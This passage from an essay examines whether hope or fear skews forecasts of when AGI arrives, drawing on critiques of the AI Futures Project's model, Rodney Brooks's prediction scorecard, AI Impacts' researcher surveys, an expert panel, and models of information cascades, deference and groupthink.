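The model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In one version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings, in months, is then

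4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

So after 45 months AI can complete tasks of infinite length, regardless of what it could do at the start. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had given this version about 40% weight and treated the 10% figure as certain. The critic also fitted two curves to the 11 available data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached tasks of infinite length by 2030 and the other predicted tasks of only a few months.

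In Kunda's account, a wish can influence a conclusion only when the reasoner has this kind of freedom, and at least one of the published reasons for the steeper curve was poor. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made faster-than-exponential growth more likely. The critic showed that this effect, if real, would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

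The AI Futures Project accepted that a graph it had shared widely didn't represent its model. It later found that AI's performance on long coding tasks had kept pace with a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027, but had advanced at only 66% of the speed shown in the graph. The graph had made the forecast look more extreme than it was.

Several of these errors favour early dates, which is what motivated reasoning would produce. But a critic who thinks a forecast is too early will look hardest for the mistakes that made it early, so the list may not be representative. Lifland's use of the model also suggests that he wasn't strongly biased towards early dates. It gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he thought the model probably had flaws he didn't know about.

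### How the authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given over the years. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some older forecasts were for slightly different events. The last row is an estimate from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

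| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

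The scenario's 2027 was roughly the year its authors thought most likely, while the January 2026 dates were medians, which come later when a forecaster sees a substantial chance of a long delay. Several newspapers compared the two directly and reported a retreat from 2027. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario's publication, not four.

The 2025 revisions are some of the best evidence about motive in this record, because they don't show the resistance to unwelcome news that Bénabou and Tirole expect. After April 2025, Kokotajlo's reputation depended more than ever on an early date, but he moved his date later more than once, even though doing so brought him mocking headlines. Lifland did the same, partly because of corrections to the model. When AI progressed faster than they expected in early 2026, both moved their dates earlier again, and the project's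 later updates have continued in that direction.

The revisions can't rule out a constant bias, though, and wishful thinking could have influenced some of the choices behind them. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier in April 2026, partly because he reduced the length of task that AI would have to complete before it could replace human programmers. He cut it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With AI's task length doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. No measurement shows whether one year or three is right.

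Lifland's earlier record raises a different suspicion, that his first median was too late and he adjusted it too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his median five times, each time to an earlier date. If he had been taking full account of the evidence all along, some of the surprises should have moved it later. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about one time in 16. He has said he started late because in 2021 he assumed that people interested in AI and its dangers were biased towards early dates, or were in the field because they already expected them, and he corrected for this. The assumption was reasonable, but he probably corrected too much.

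### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who preserved the story of Maes's plot, has kept the most careful record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Under the rules in Brooks (2019), "no earlier than 2028" is right if the thing hasn't happened before 2028, and "by 2028" is right if it has happened by the end of that year. "Not in my lifetime" means after 2049, and his use of it for technologies in his own field is a small counterexample to the Maes–Garreau law.

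Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had held up and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Some of his successes are impressive. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which offended some enthusiasts at the time, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

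The rules favor Brooks, though, because most of his predictions are "no earlier than" predictions, which count as right if the event comes much later or never. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions ahead of time. He scored six as correct, all of them "no earlier than" predictions. One of these said that robots able to help old people wash and get out of bed would not arrive before 2028, and he now thinks they are much further away. The seventh, which said that tourists would be making weekly trips to the edge of space by 2026, failed.

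Brooks's scoring also involves judgement. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between any two points they chose in a major American city before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already does this. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's staff can give the cars instructions from a distance when they are stuck. He had written in January 2019 that a truly driverless service could have no human operating the car remotely, so this is less of an excuse than it looks. Whether telling a car to ignore a dead traffic light counts as operating it is a matter of opinion. For another prediction, that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he relaxed the rule and agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

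He judged himself more generously on AI. He had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as that next big thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. But language models are themselves a form of deep learning, the approach whose limits he expected to become plain. His 2026 summary leaves out the words "beyond deep learning". As originally worded, the prediction has not come true so far, a result that a sceptic of deep learning would not want.

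Brooks also has a stake in these predictions. He has worked in the field for fifty years and founded robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he is scornful of the humanoid robots that newer companies are promoting. This background gives him a reason to expect others to fail, but it is also how he learned how hard it is to build a robot that works in a real house. His record doesn't show how much his predictions reflect that motive rather than his knowledge, but he has been right about household robots so far.

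Brooks's scorecard can't show who is right about AGI. He has pointed out that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and most of the predictions he has scored concern the deployment of cars, robots and rockets. *AI 2027* is mostly about software written inside a few companies. Brooks's two predictions closest to AGI are still open. He expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and no robot in his lifetime that understands its own existence as well as a six-year-old understands people.

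## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

People who publish a date for human-level AI are self-selected, and each defines the term in their own way. Someone who runs a survey can ask thousands of researchers the same question in the same month, and can compare the answers of those who hope for AI with the answers of those who fear it. Those who run these surveys have mostly wanted to know when AI will arrive, so their findings about motives are largely a by-product.

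### AGI researchers and everyone else

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the public predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database by who made them. It reduces each prediction to a single year, roughly the first year in which the person thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The table shows the predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
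| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers at every level of optimism. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

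These groups are small and rough. A colleague of Grace's sorted people quickly, mostly from what he knew of them, and he probably knew some of their dates already. The line between a futurist and someone who merely talks about the future was blurry, so the 70 years between those two groups mean little. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more solid, and Grace offers three explanations for it:

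- **The planning fallacy.** People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AGI is these researchers' own project.
- **Expertise.** AGI researchers may have seen evidence that hasn't reached everyone else yet.
- **Selection.** AI researchers who think AGI is close are more likely to start working on it.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other researchers, without anyone changing their guess or letting a wish affect it. Suppose ten equally well-informed researchers honestly guess 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100 and 2150, for a median of 2055. If only the three with the earliest guesses go into AGI research and talk about it publicly, the public hears a median of 2035. The other seven have a median of 2070, which is 35 years later.

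That gap would overstate how wrong the AGI researchers are. If the best estimate is the median of all ten, the three who joined are 20 years too early and the seven who stayed out are 15 years too late. AI Impacts makes the same point about the real groups and treats the gaps between them as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. The limit holds only if there is no large effect in the other direction. If AGI researchers knew of obstacles that outsiders had missed, for example, this would make their dates later and hide part of the selection effect.

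The planning fallacy would produce a very similar pattern. Suppose the same ten people made their guesses in 2025, then all went to work on AGI, and the work led each of them to halve their estimate of the time remaining. Their median would move from 2055 to 2040, their earliest date would move two and a half years earlier, and their latest would move more than 62 years earlier. In the selection example, the earliest dates in the two groups are 15 years apart and the latest are 110 years apart. In both cases the gap widens towards the late end, as it does in the real data. Expertise could also produce this pattern if the people who know most can rule out the latest dates. Grace considered whether the shapes of the curves could distinguish the three explanations and concluded that they couldn't.

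AI Impacts also mentions wishful thinking as a possibility, which would be just as hard to detect in these data. Researchers could learn more by asking students for their AI timelines before they choose a field and again some years later. If the gap appeared only after people joined a field, their accuracy on short-range questions would help to show whether they had learned something or deceived themselves.

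### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

Grace noted in 2015 that people who make public predictions about AI give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. She has since led a series of surveys for AI Impacts that contact researchers whether or not they have ever made a prediction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the best known of these, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to more than 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, or 15% of those they reached. AI has changed so much since then that the answers are now mainly useful as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

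Because 85% of those invited did not answer, the survey could have its own selection effect. If researchers who expect AGI soon were more likely to take part, the survey's timelines would be too short. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in advance. They also checked for it afterwards, and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. These checks are reassuring but indirect, because the beliefs of those who did not respond are unknown.

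Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the sample wasn't full of people with an ideological interest in the question. But because most participants hadn't thought about it very much, their forecasts may be closer to first impressions than to the long analyses of the AI Futures Project, even though they know a great deal about AI.

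The headline dates also don't show how much the participants disagreed. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. This average is sensitive to extreme answers. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, their average is 35%, though two of the three think it very unlikely. A minority whose hopes led them to extreme forecasts could therefore move the published date.

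AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey data and recommends showing the range of responses. It uses the median expert instead of the average, which changes the result a lot, but expresses very low confidence that this is an improvement. In the reanalysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. These experts publish at the same conferences, and most have never taken a public position they would need to defend.

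### What the wording does

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their average forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their average forecast reached 50% in 2116.

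The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Both questions told participants to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, so the gap shouldn't reflect the time businesses would take to adopt the machines, as people sometimes suggest. The researchers don't know what caused it. One possible cause is that, before the question about all occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Another possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

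A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the participants received a list of years and gave the probability that machines would have reached the milestone by each one. The other half received probabilities and gave the years. For the question about tasks, the first group's 50% point was 34 years away and the second group's was 17.

Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so the 17-year difference can't come from what people wanted. It is almost as large as the 18-year difference between the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. When two surveys differ, a change of wording could therefore produce a difference that someone might attribute to the respondents' hopes. The effect of wording also suggests that most researchers don't hold a firm belief about the date. In Kunda's account, a wish has the most influence when many answers are defensible,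 and here the same population gave answers decades apart.

The wording also lets readers who would like AGI to be close quote 2047 and those who would like it to be far away quote 2116, and both can truthfully say that thousands of AI researchers agree with them.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the forecast for when AI could do every task was 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, 13 years earlier, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but participants from those two venues gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift.

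OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and AI progress was rapid in general. But dates for more concrete milestones moved much less. Of 32 specific tasks in both surveys, participants moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Part of the difference is that people already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But a person's general impression of the field can also change her view of when AI will do everything, whereas her view of when it will fold laundry depends on fairly specific evidence.

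A constant wish for early AI can't explain the sudden change in researchers' dates, because it would have made their 2022 dates too early as well. The shift could come from new evidence, excitement, or hearing colleagues and newspapers talk about AGI as if it were close.

Two other results bear more directly on motives. One concerns people's attachment to their own skills, which should lead them to believe that their work will be hard to automate. Between 2016 and 2023, participants' forecasts for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers moved later, but their forecast for AI researchers, their own field, moved earlier. That shift doesn't fit a wish to protect their sense of their own importance, although some of them may have liked the idea of AI that improves itself.

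Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years when researchers directly forecast when AI would reach that level on all tasks. If a wish for early AI had distorted the direct forecasts, we might expect the projection to give a later date, but it gave an earlier one. This is weak evidence against such distortion, because enthusiasm could also inflate researchers' sense of how far their area has come, and because success in one area is easier than in all of them.

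Some differences between groups remain unexplained. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups had published at the same venues, so it's harder to attribute the difference to who enters the field. They may have had different hopes for AI or read the question differently.

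The participants may also have misjudged which tasks are hard for AI. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Nine months after the survey, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems are easier than research, but the result was an early sign that AI would advance in mathematics sooner than the participants expected.

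### The newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the method. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The table gives the year in which each round's forecast reached 50%.

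| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasts under the two wordings still differed by 56 years. The team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the team uses to find people to survey. These researchers have the most inside knowledge and the most money at stake, so under-representing them could make the result less biased or less informed. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected.

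Four rounds of survey results allow a rough check of whether researchers' forecasts change with their mood. If they do, the forecast dates should get later as researchers become more pessimistic.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median researcher's probability of an extremely good long-run outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The theory predicts that the forecast date for AI being able to do every task would then move later, but it moved a year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the date moved 13 years earlier. This fits the theory, though that year's AI progress is a more obvious cause. Between 2023 and 2024, according to Portfolio, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%, but the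 date again moved earlier, by five years.

Dates moved in the predicted direction in one of the three comparisons. The check is crude because different people answered each time, and AI was improving throughout, which would have brought dates forward regardless of what people wished. People may also have grown more afraid because they had come to expect AI sooner. Still, these comparisons don't show a strong influence of mood on the average date.

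A more recent poll shows how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both that AGI exists or will within five years and that it needs a breakthrough. They may expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but if AGI were defined as a machine that can do every human task, it is hard to imagine a fifth of researchers saying that it already exists.

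### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and compares their answers. The median expert forecast for AGI, as the panel demandingly defines it, is 2050, assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

Asking people to forecast when a panel will agree that AGI has arrived avoids the need for an objective test, but their answers then also depend on how they expect the panel to judge. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will refuse to admit it until 2045 might reasonably answer 2045. If she believes other experts are motivated sceptics, her forecast will be late even though she isn't one herself.

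An earlier round had a similar problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days. But the question had asked which scenario would match reality *best*, and what share of the panel would say so. Someone who expected AI to fall well short of the rapid scenario could still choose it as the closest match. After readers pointed this out, a member of the institute's staff agreed that the figure needed the qualification and promised to add it. Critics also complained that the question was so confusing that one of the panel's own forecasters had misdescribed it.

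The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's short-range questions are clearer, and their outcomes will show sooner whether its members are too sceptical. Several use the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took humans 1.5 hours. The panel asked how long these tasks would be by the end of the year, and when they would reach eight hours.

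| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If the doubling time were four months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, AI would reach roughly 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' date for eight hours would be right only if progress slowed much more sharply. If AI reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours during 2030, the doubling time would have lengthened to about three years. The two medians may come from different people, and a forecaster who sees a substantial chance that progress will stall will give a late median for a distant threshold.

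Todd's scoring showed that experts have been too cautious about such measures before. The timing of the 2026 survey also put them at a disadvantage, because METR added a preview of Anthropic's newer Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, near the end of the survey period.

People might underestimate progress because they dread AI or are attached to the view that it will disappoint. They might also do so because they underestimate exponential growth, have seen other trends flatten, or distrust a single benchmark. And people need no special motive to assume that next year will be less dramatic than the last.

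Comparing the groups gives a weak test of whether professional motives bias the experts. Superforecasters have no career in AI to protect and no particular reason to feel that machines threaten their expertise in it. If a professional motive were making the experts too cautious, they should have given much lower figures than the superforecasters for the end of 2026, but the two medians were almost identical. On the question about eight hours, the experts' date was two years later than the superforecasters', which fits motivated scepticism better, but the experts may also know more about what makes long tasks hard. The public gave the latest dates. Many of them may dislike the idea of powerful AI, but they also know the least about the trend.

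These results also fit poorly with a simple selection effect, in which people become AI experts because they are optimistic about progress. Such experts should expect more progress than superforecasters do, but on these two questions the experts expected slightly less. Selection may affect dates for AGI more than forecasts of next year's measurements, because there is less evidence about AGI dates to correct a person's initial outlook.

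### Do people who hope for AI expect it sooner?

To test for wishful thinking more directly, AI Impacts has suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity also expect it sooner.

Apparently nobody has published a test of whether researchers who are more hopeful about human-level AI also expect it sooner, although the data exist. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked every participant how likely various outcomes of human-level AI were, from extremely good to extremely bad, and asked roughly 1,700 of them when machines would be able to do every task. They report the answers to each question separately and have put the anonymised data online. A sample of 1,700 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as .07. If dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, a correlation of that size means that someone one standard deviation more hopeful than average gives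 a date about one year earlier, on average. Finding no correlation would therefore make a large effect of hope on these researchers' dates unlikely.

An analyst would need to compare people who received the same wording, because answers change so much depending on whether the question lists years or probabilities. She would also need to allow for where people studied. The question about outcomes is imperfect too, because it measures what people believe AI will do, and a person can think that AI will probably turn out well and still want more time to prepare. Another question from 2023 comes closer to measuring what people want. It asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people feel most optimistic about humanity's future. 16% chose "much faster", 23% "somewhat faster", 27% the current speed, 30% "somewhat slower", and 5% "much slower". An analyst could compare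 people who want faster progress with people who want slower progress, since there are plenty of both.

The closest published evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in AI. Most were academics, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge that he had taken part in. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He asked when we *should* build it, not when it will arrive, and answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to think of AI as a tool that humans can switch off, and less likely to worry about catastrophe.

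Field asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The average was 3.18 among academics, 2.93 among people in industry and 1.86 among safety researchers. Safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", yet they were the least inclined to call it distant, which is the opposite of what we would expect from wishful thinking.

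This pattern isn't strong evidence against wishful thinking, though. The safety researchers' nine average scores in the survey are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. The statement also mixes two opinions, since someone could think that AGI is 50 years away and well worth worrying about, or five years away and harmless. Selection could easily produce the pattern too, because people who expect dangerous AI soon have the best reason to go into safety research.

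Selection would complicate the test on the larger survey in the same way. If some researchers wish AI would come later because they expect it soon, they will weaken or even reverse the correlation that wishful thinking would otherwise produce. A positive correlation would also be ambiguous, because a researcher who thinks current methods work well might conclude both that AGI is close and that engineers will be able to control it, without wanting either to be true. Following the same people for several years would help separate these explanations by showing whether their hopes change before or after their predicted dates do.

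## How shared circles shape timelines

A survey counts each researcher's predicted date as a separate answer, but researchers talk to one another. Someone who has never worked out an AI timeline can hear one over lunch, repeat it to a friend, and later hear it back as apparent confirmation. Deference can spread one person's wishful estimate, but a group can also settle on a bad estimate when nobody wants a particular answer.

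### Copying the people who spoke first

In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop adding their own information. Suppose researchers take turns saying, in front of each other, whether AGI will come before or after 2040, and both seem equally likely at the start. Each has one private piece of evidence, perhaps from her own experiment, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Anyone who sees a tie follows her own evidence.

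The first researcher has only her own evidence, so she gives the answer it supports. If the second researcher's evidence points the other way, she sees a tie and goes with her own. So if the first two give the same answer, the third knows that both had evidence for it. Even if her own evidence points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one, so she does best to copy them. The fourth researcher then learns nothing new from the third's answer and copies as well, as does everyone after her.

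The first two researchers are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 42% of cases, their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. Of the pairs that agree, 9 in 58 are wrong, so the group ends up copying a wrong answer about 16% of the time. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying makes sense for each of them. But if 101 researchers had written down their evidence privately and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000.

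A visitor who finds 100 researchers in agreement should be only about 84% confident that they are right, because their agreement rests on two pieces of evidence. Two pieces of public evidence on the other side would offset those two, so opinion in a cascade can look solid for years and then change quickly on modest news.

Forecasters who give probabilities are less prone to cascades. If the first says 70%, the second will say 84% if her evidence agrees and 50% if it doesn't, so the third can work out what the second knew. Cascades are more likely where people see only a yes-or-no fact about others, such as whether a colleague has left academia for an AI company or whether a friend has "short timelines".

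### One opinion counted many times

Numbers can still mislead people who don't know where they came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* is a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. It suggests that few people who report a timeline have formed their own view, and that they treat each other's dates as independent when everything they know goes back to perhaps ten people.

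A reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would very soon reach some threshold, though he no longer remembered which one. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions he had heard were therefore largely one opinion. It proved correct about a year later, when AI reached the threshold.

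There is a standard formula for how much such opinions are worth. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and any two of them have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty friends whose errors correlate at 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent forecasters (20/10.5). Adding more friends hardly helps, because this number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. If each friend's error has a standard deviation of 12 years, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 8.7 years, compared with 2.7 years if they were independent. Someone who treats them as independent will therefore think their average is about three times as precise as it is. The real correlation is unknown, since nobody can calculate errors about AGI until it arrives, though a researcher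 could estimate the correlation for forecasts of next year's test scores.

Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If hope has made all twenty dates five years too early, their average will be five years too early as well.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, a philosophical paper on how groups handle information, Nguyen compares this kind of mistake to reading identical copies of a newspaper and growing more confident with each one. He also describes a man who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a circle of people he trusts because they believe in it too. Even if each of them reached that view independently, their agreement should hardly reassure him, because he chose them for it. The same applies to someone who follows only the AI commentators who "get it".

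Agreement among people who defer to others can still be evidence that they are right. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing haven't analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons for trusting the specialists who have. A hundred people who adopt a forecaster's date after checking her methods and past record are better evidence than a hundred who adopt it because she is famous.

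### Whom forecasters defer to

In October 2022, 91 volunteers from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whose timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were their own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, and two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, came next. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order slightly but not the overall result.

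Even this short list overstates the number of independent sources. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together in one analysis because they thought the three forecasters' views depended on similar assumptions. Anyone who relied on Cotra's 2020 model also inherited its underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve, which made their dates too late regardless of what they hoped or feared.

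Anyone on the forums could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical of forum users, let alone of people who work on AI. Respondents ranked names without saying how much weight they gave them, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra looks the same as someone who slightly preferred her to five others. It is also unclear how much thought someone must give a borrowed view before it counts as their own. The survey probably understates deference, because people on these forums admire independent thinking, which gave respondents a reason to name themselves. One forum user later suspected that respondents had named themselves when they really had confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

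No similar survey seems to have followed. The ranking is probably out of date, because *AI 2027* has since made Kokotajlo much better known. Leading forecasters defer too, as Kokotajlo did in his 2026 update.

Forecasters are often advised to keep both an independent date, based on the arguments and evidence they have assessed themselves, and an all-things-considered date, which also takes into account what other people believe. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 2030, and nineteen others each have independent evidence for 2050. The first forecaster announces 2030, then each of the others in turn announces the average of her own date and all the dates she has heard. The second says 2040. The third averages 2030, 2040 and her own 2050, and also says 2040, as does everyone after her. The twenty independent dates average 2049, but nineteen people say 2040 because each included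 the first speaker's date, directly and through the averages she heard. If each had also announced her independent date, the last speaker could have worked out the average of 2049.

Keeping the two dates separate is hard, and some readers of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* said that theirs tend to blur together. One pointed out that people can defer without noticing. A forecaster hears a technical argument from someone she admires, accepts it partly because of who made it, and counts the result as her independent view. She may also never have heard the counterarguments, because the person who passed on the argument didn't know them or didn't mention them. The post suggests the easier habit of saying where a date came from. "I just use Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most" is more useful to a listener than "2040" alone.

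### Like-minded company

People who lean the same way on a subject often lean further after discussing it together, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. It can happen even if everyone argues honestly. Suppose five friends each expect AGI fairly soon, each for a different reason, and all know the same objection. After an evening's discussion, each has heard five reasons to expect AGI soon and only one to doubt it, so each moves her date earlier. Five sceptics would move their dates later in the same way, and both groups would be mistaking the arguments they had heard for all the arguments there are.

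The dates people hear from outside the circle may also be a skewed sample. A common claim is that people repeat startling forecasts more often than dull ones, since "AGI in three years" is a better story than "AGI in the next century". If 20 out of 100 forecasters give startlingly early dates, and people repeat each of those forecasts five times as often as each of the others, about 56% of the forecasts a listener hears will be early ones. The claim is plausible and fits AI Impacts' reasoning about which predictions people publish, but nobody seems to have measured how often people repeat each kind of forecast. What startles people also depends on what they already expect, so late dates may spread faster among those who expect AGI soon.

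Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with other views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear them, perhaps because people befriend those who resemble them and get their news from their friends. In an echo chamber, members may hear other views often, but they have learned to distrust outsiders who hold them. Someone in a bubble needs to hear the missing arguments, but someone in an echo chamber may take those arguments as further proof that outsiders are dishonest or deluded.

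Accusations of motivated reasoning can help build an echo chamber. If people in one circle believe that anyone who gives a late date can't face the truth, hearing more late dates gives them no reason to reconsider. The same is true of early dates for people who believe that anyone who gives one is selling something. A reader of the post on deference described a related habit among people who worry about AI. When Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, argues that it can't lead to AGI, some of them may respond by expecting AGI even sooner, though distrust of Marcus is at most a reason to ignore him.

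The best-known forecasting circles are probably not echo chambers in Nguyen's full sense. The AI Futures Project, for example, accepted and published several corrections from an outside critic of its model. But no one appears to have measured how much people who expect AGI at different dates trust each other.

### When denial spreads

Cascades, double counting and polarisation can all happen without anyone wanting a particular date. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) modelled groups whose members want their joint project to succeed. They all receive the same public news about its prospects. Because nobody has private information, members can't learn anything by watching each other, which rules out a cascade. Each member enjoys looking forward to success and so has a reason to explain bad news away, but doing so means wasting effort on a project that isn't worth it.

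How tempted a group member is to deny bad news depends on how her colleagues' denial affects her. If their denial makes things worse for everyone, accepting the news also means accepting that they are leading her towards disaster. This makes the truth more painful, so she has more reason to deny it, and denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If her colleagues' excessive optimism benefits her instead, as when volunteers work hard on a campaign that is worthwhile even in bad times, the truth is less painful and she has less reason to deny it, so denial limits itself.

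Denial can become so contagious that the same group could settle into either realism or denial, and stay there. In the basic version of the model, this is possible when

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

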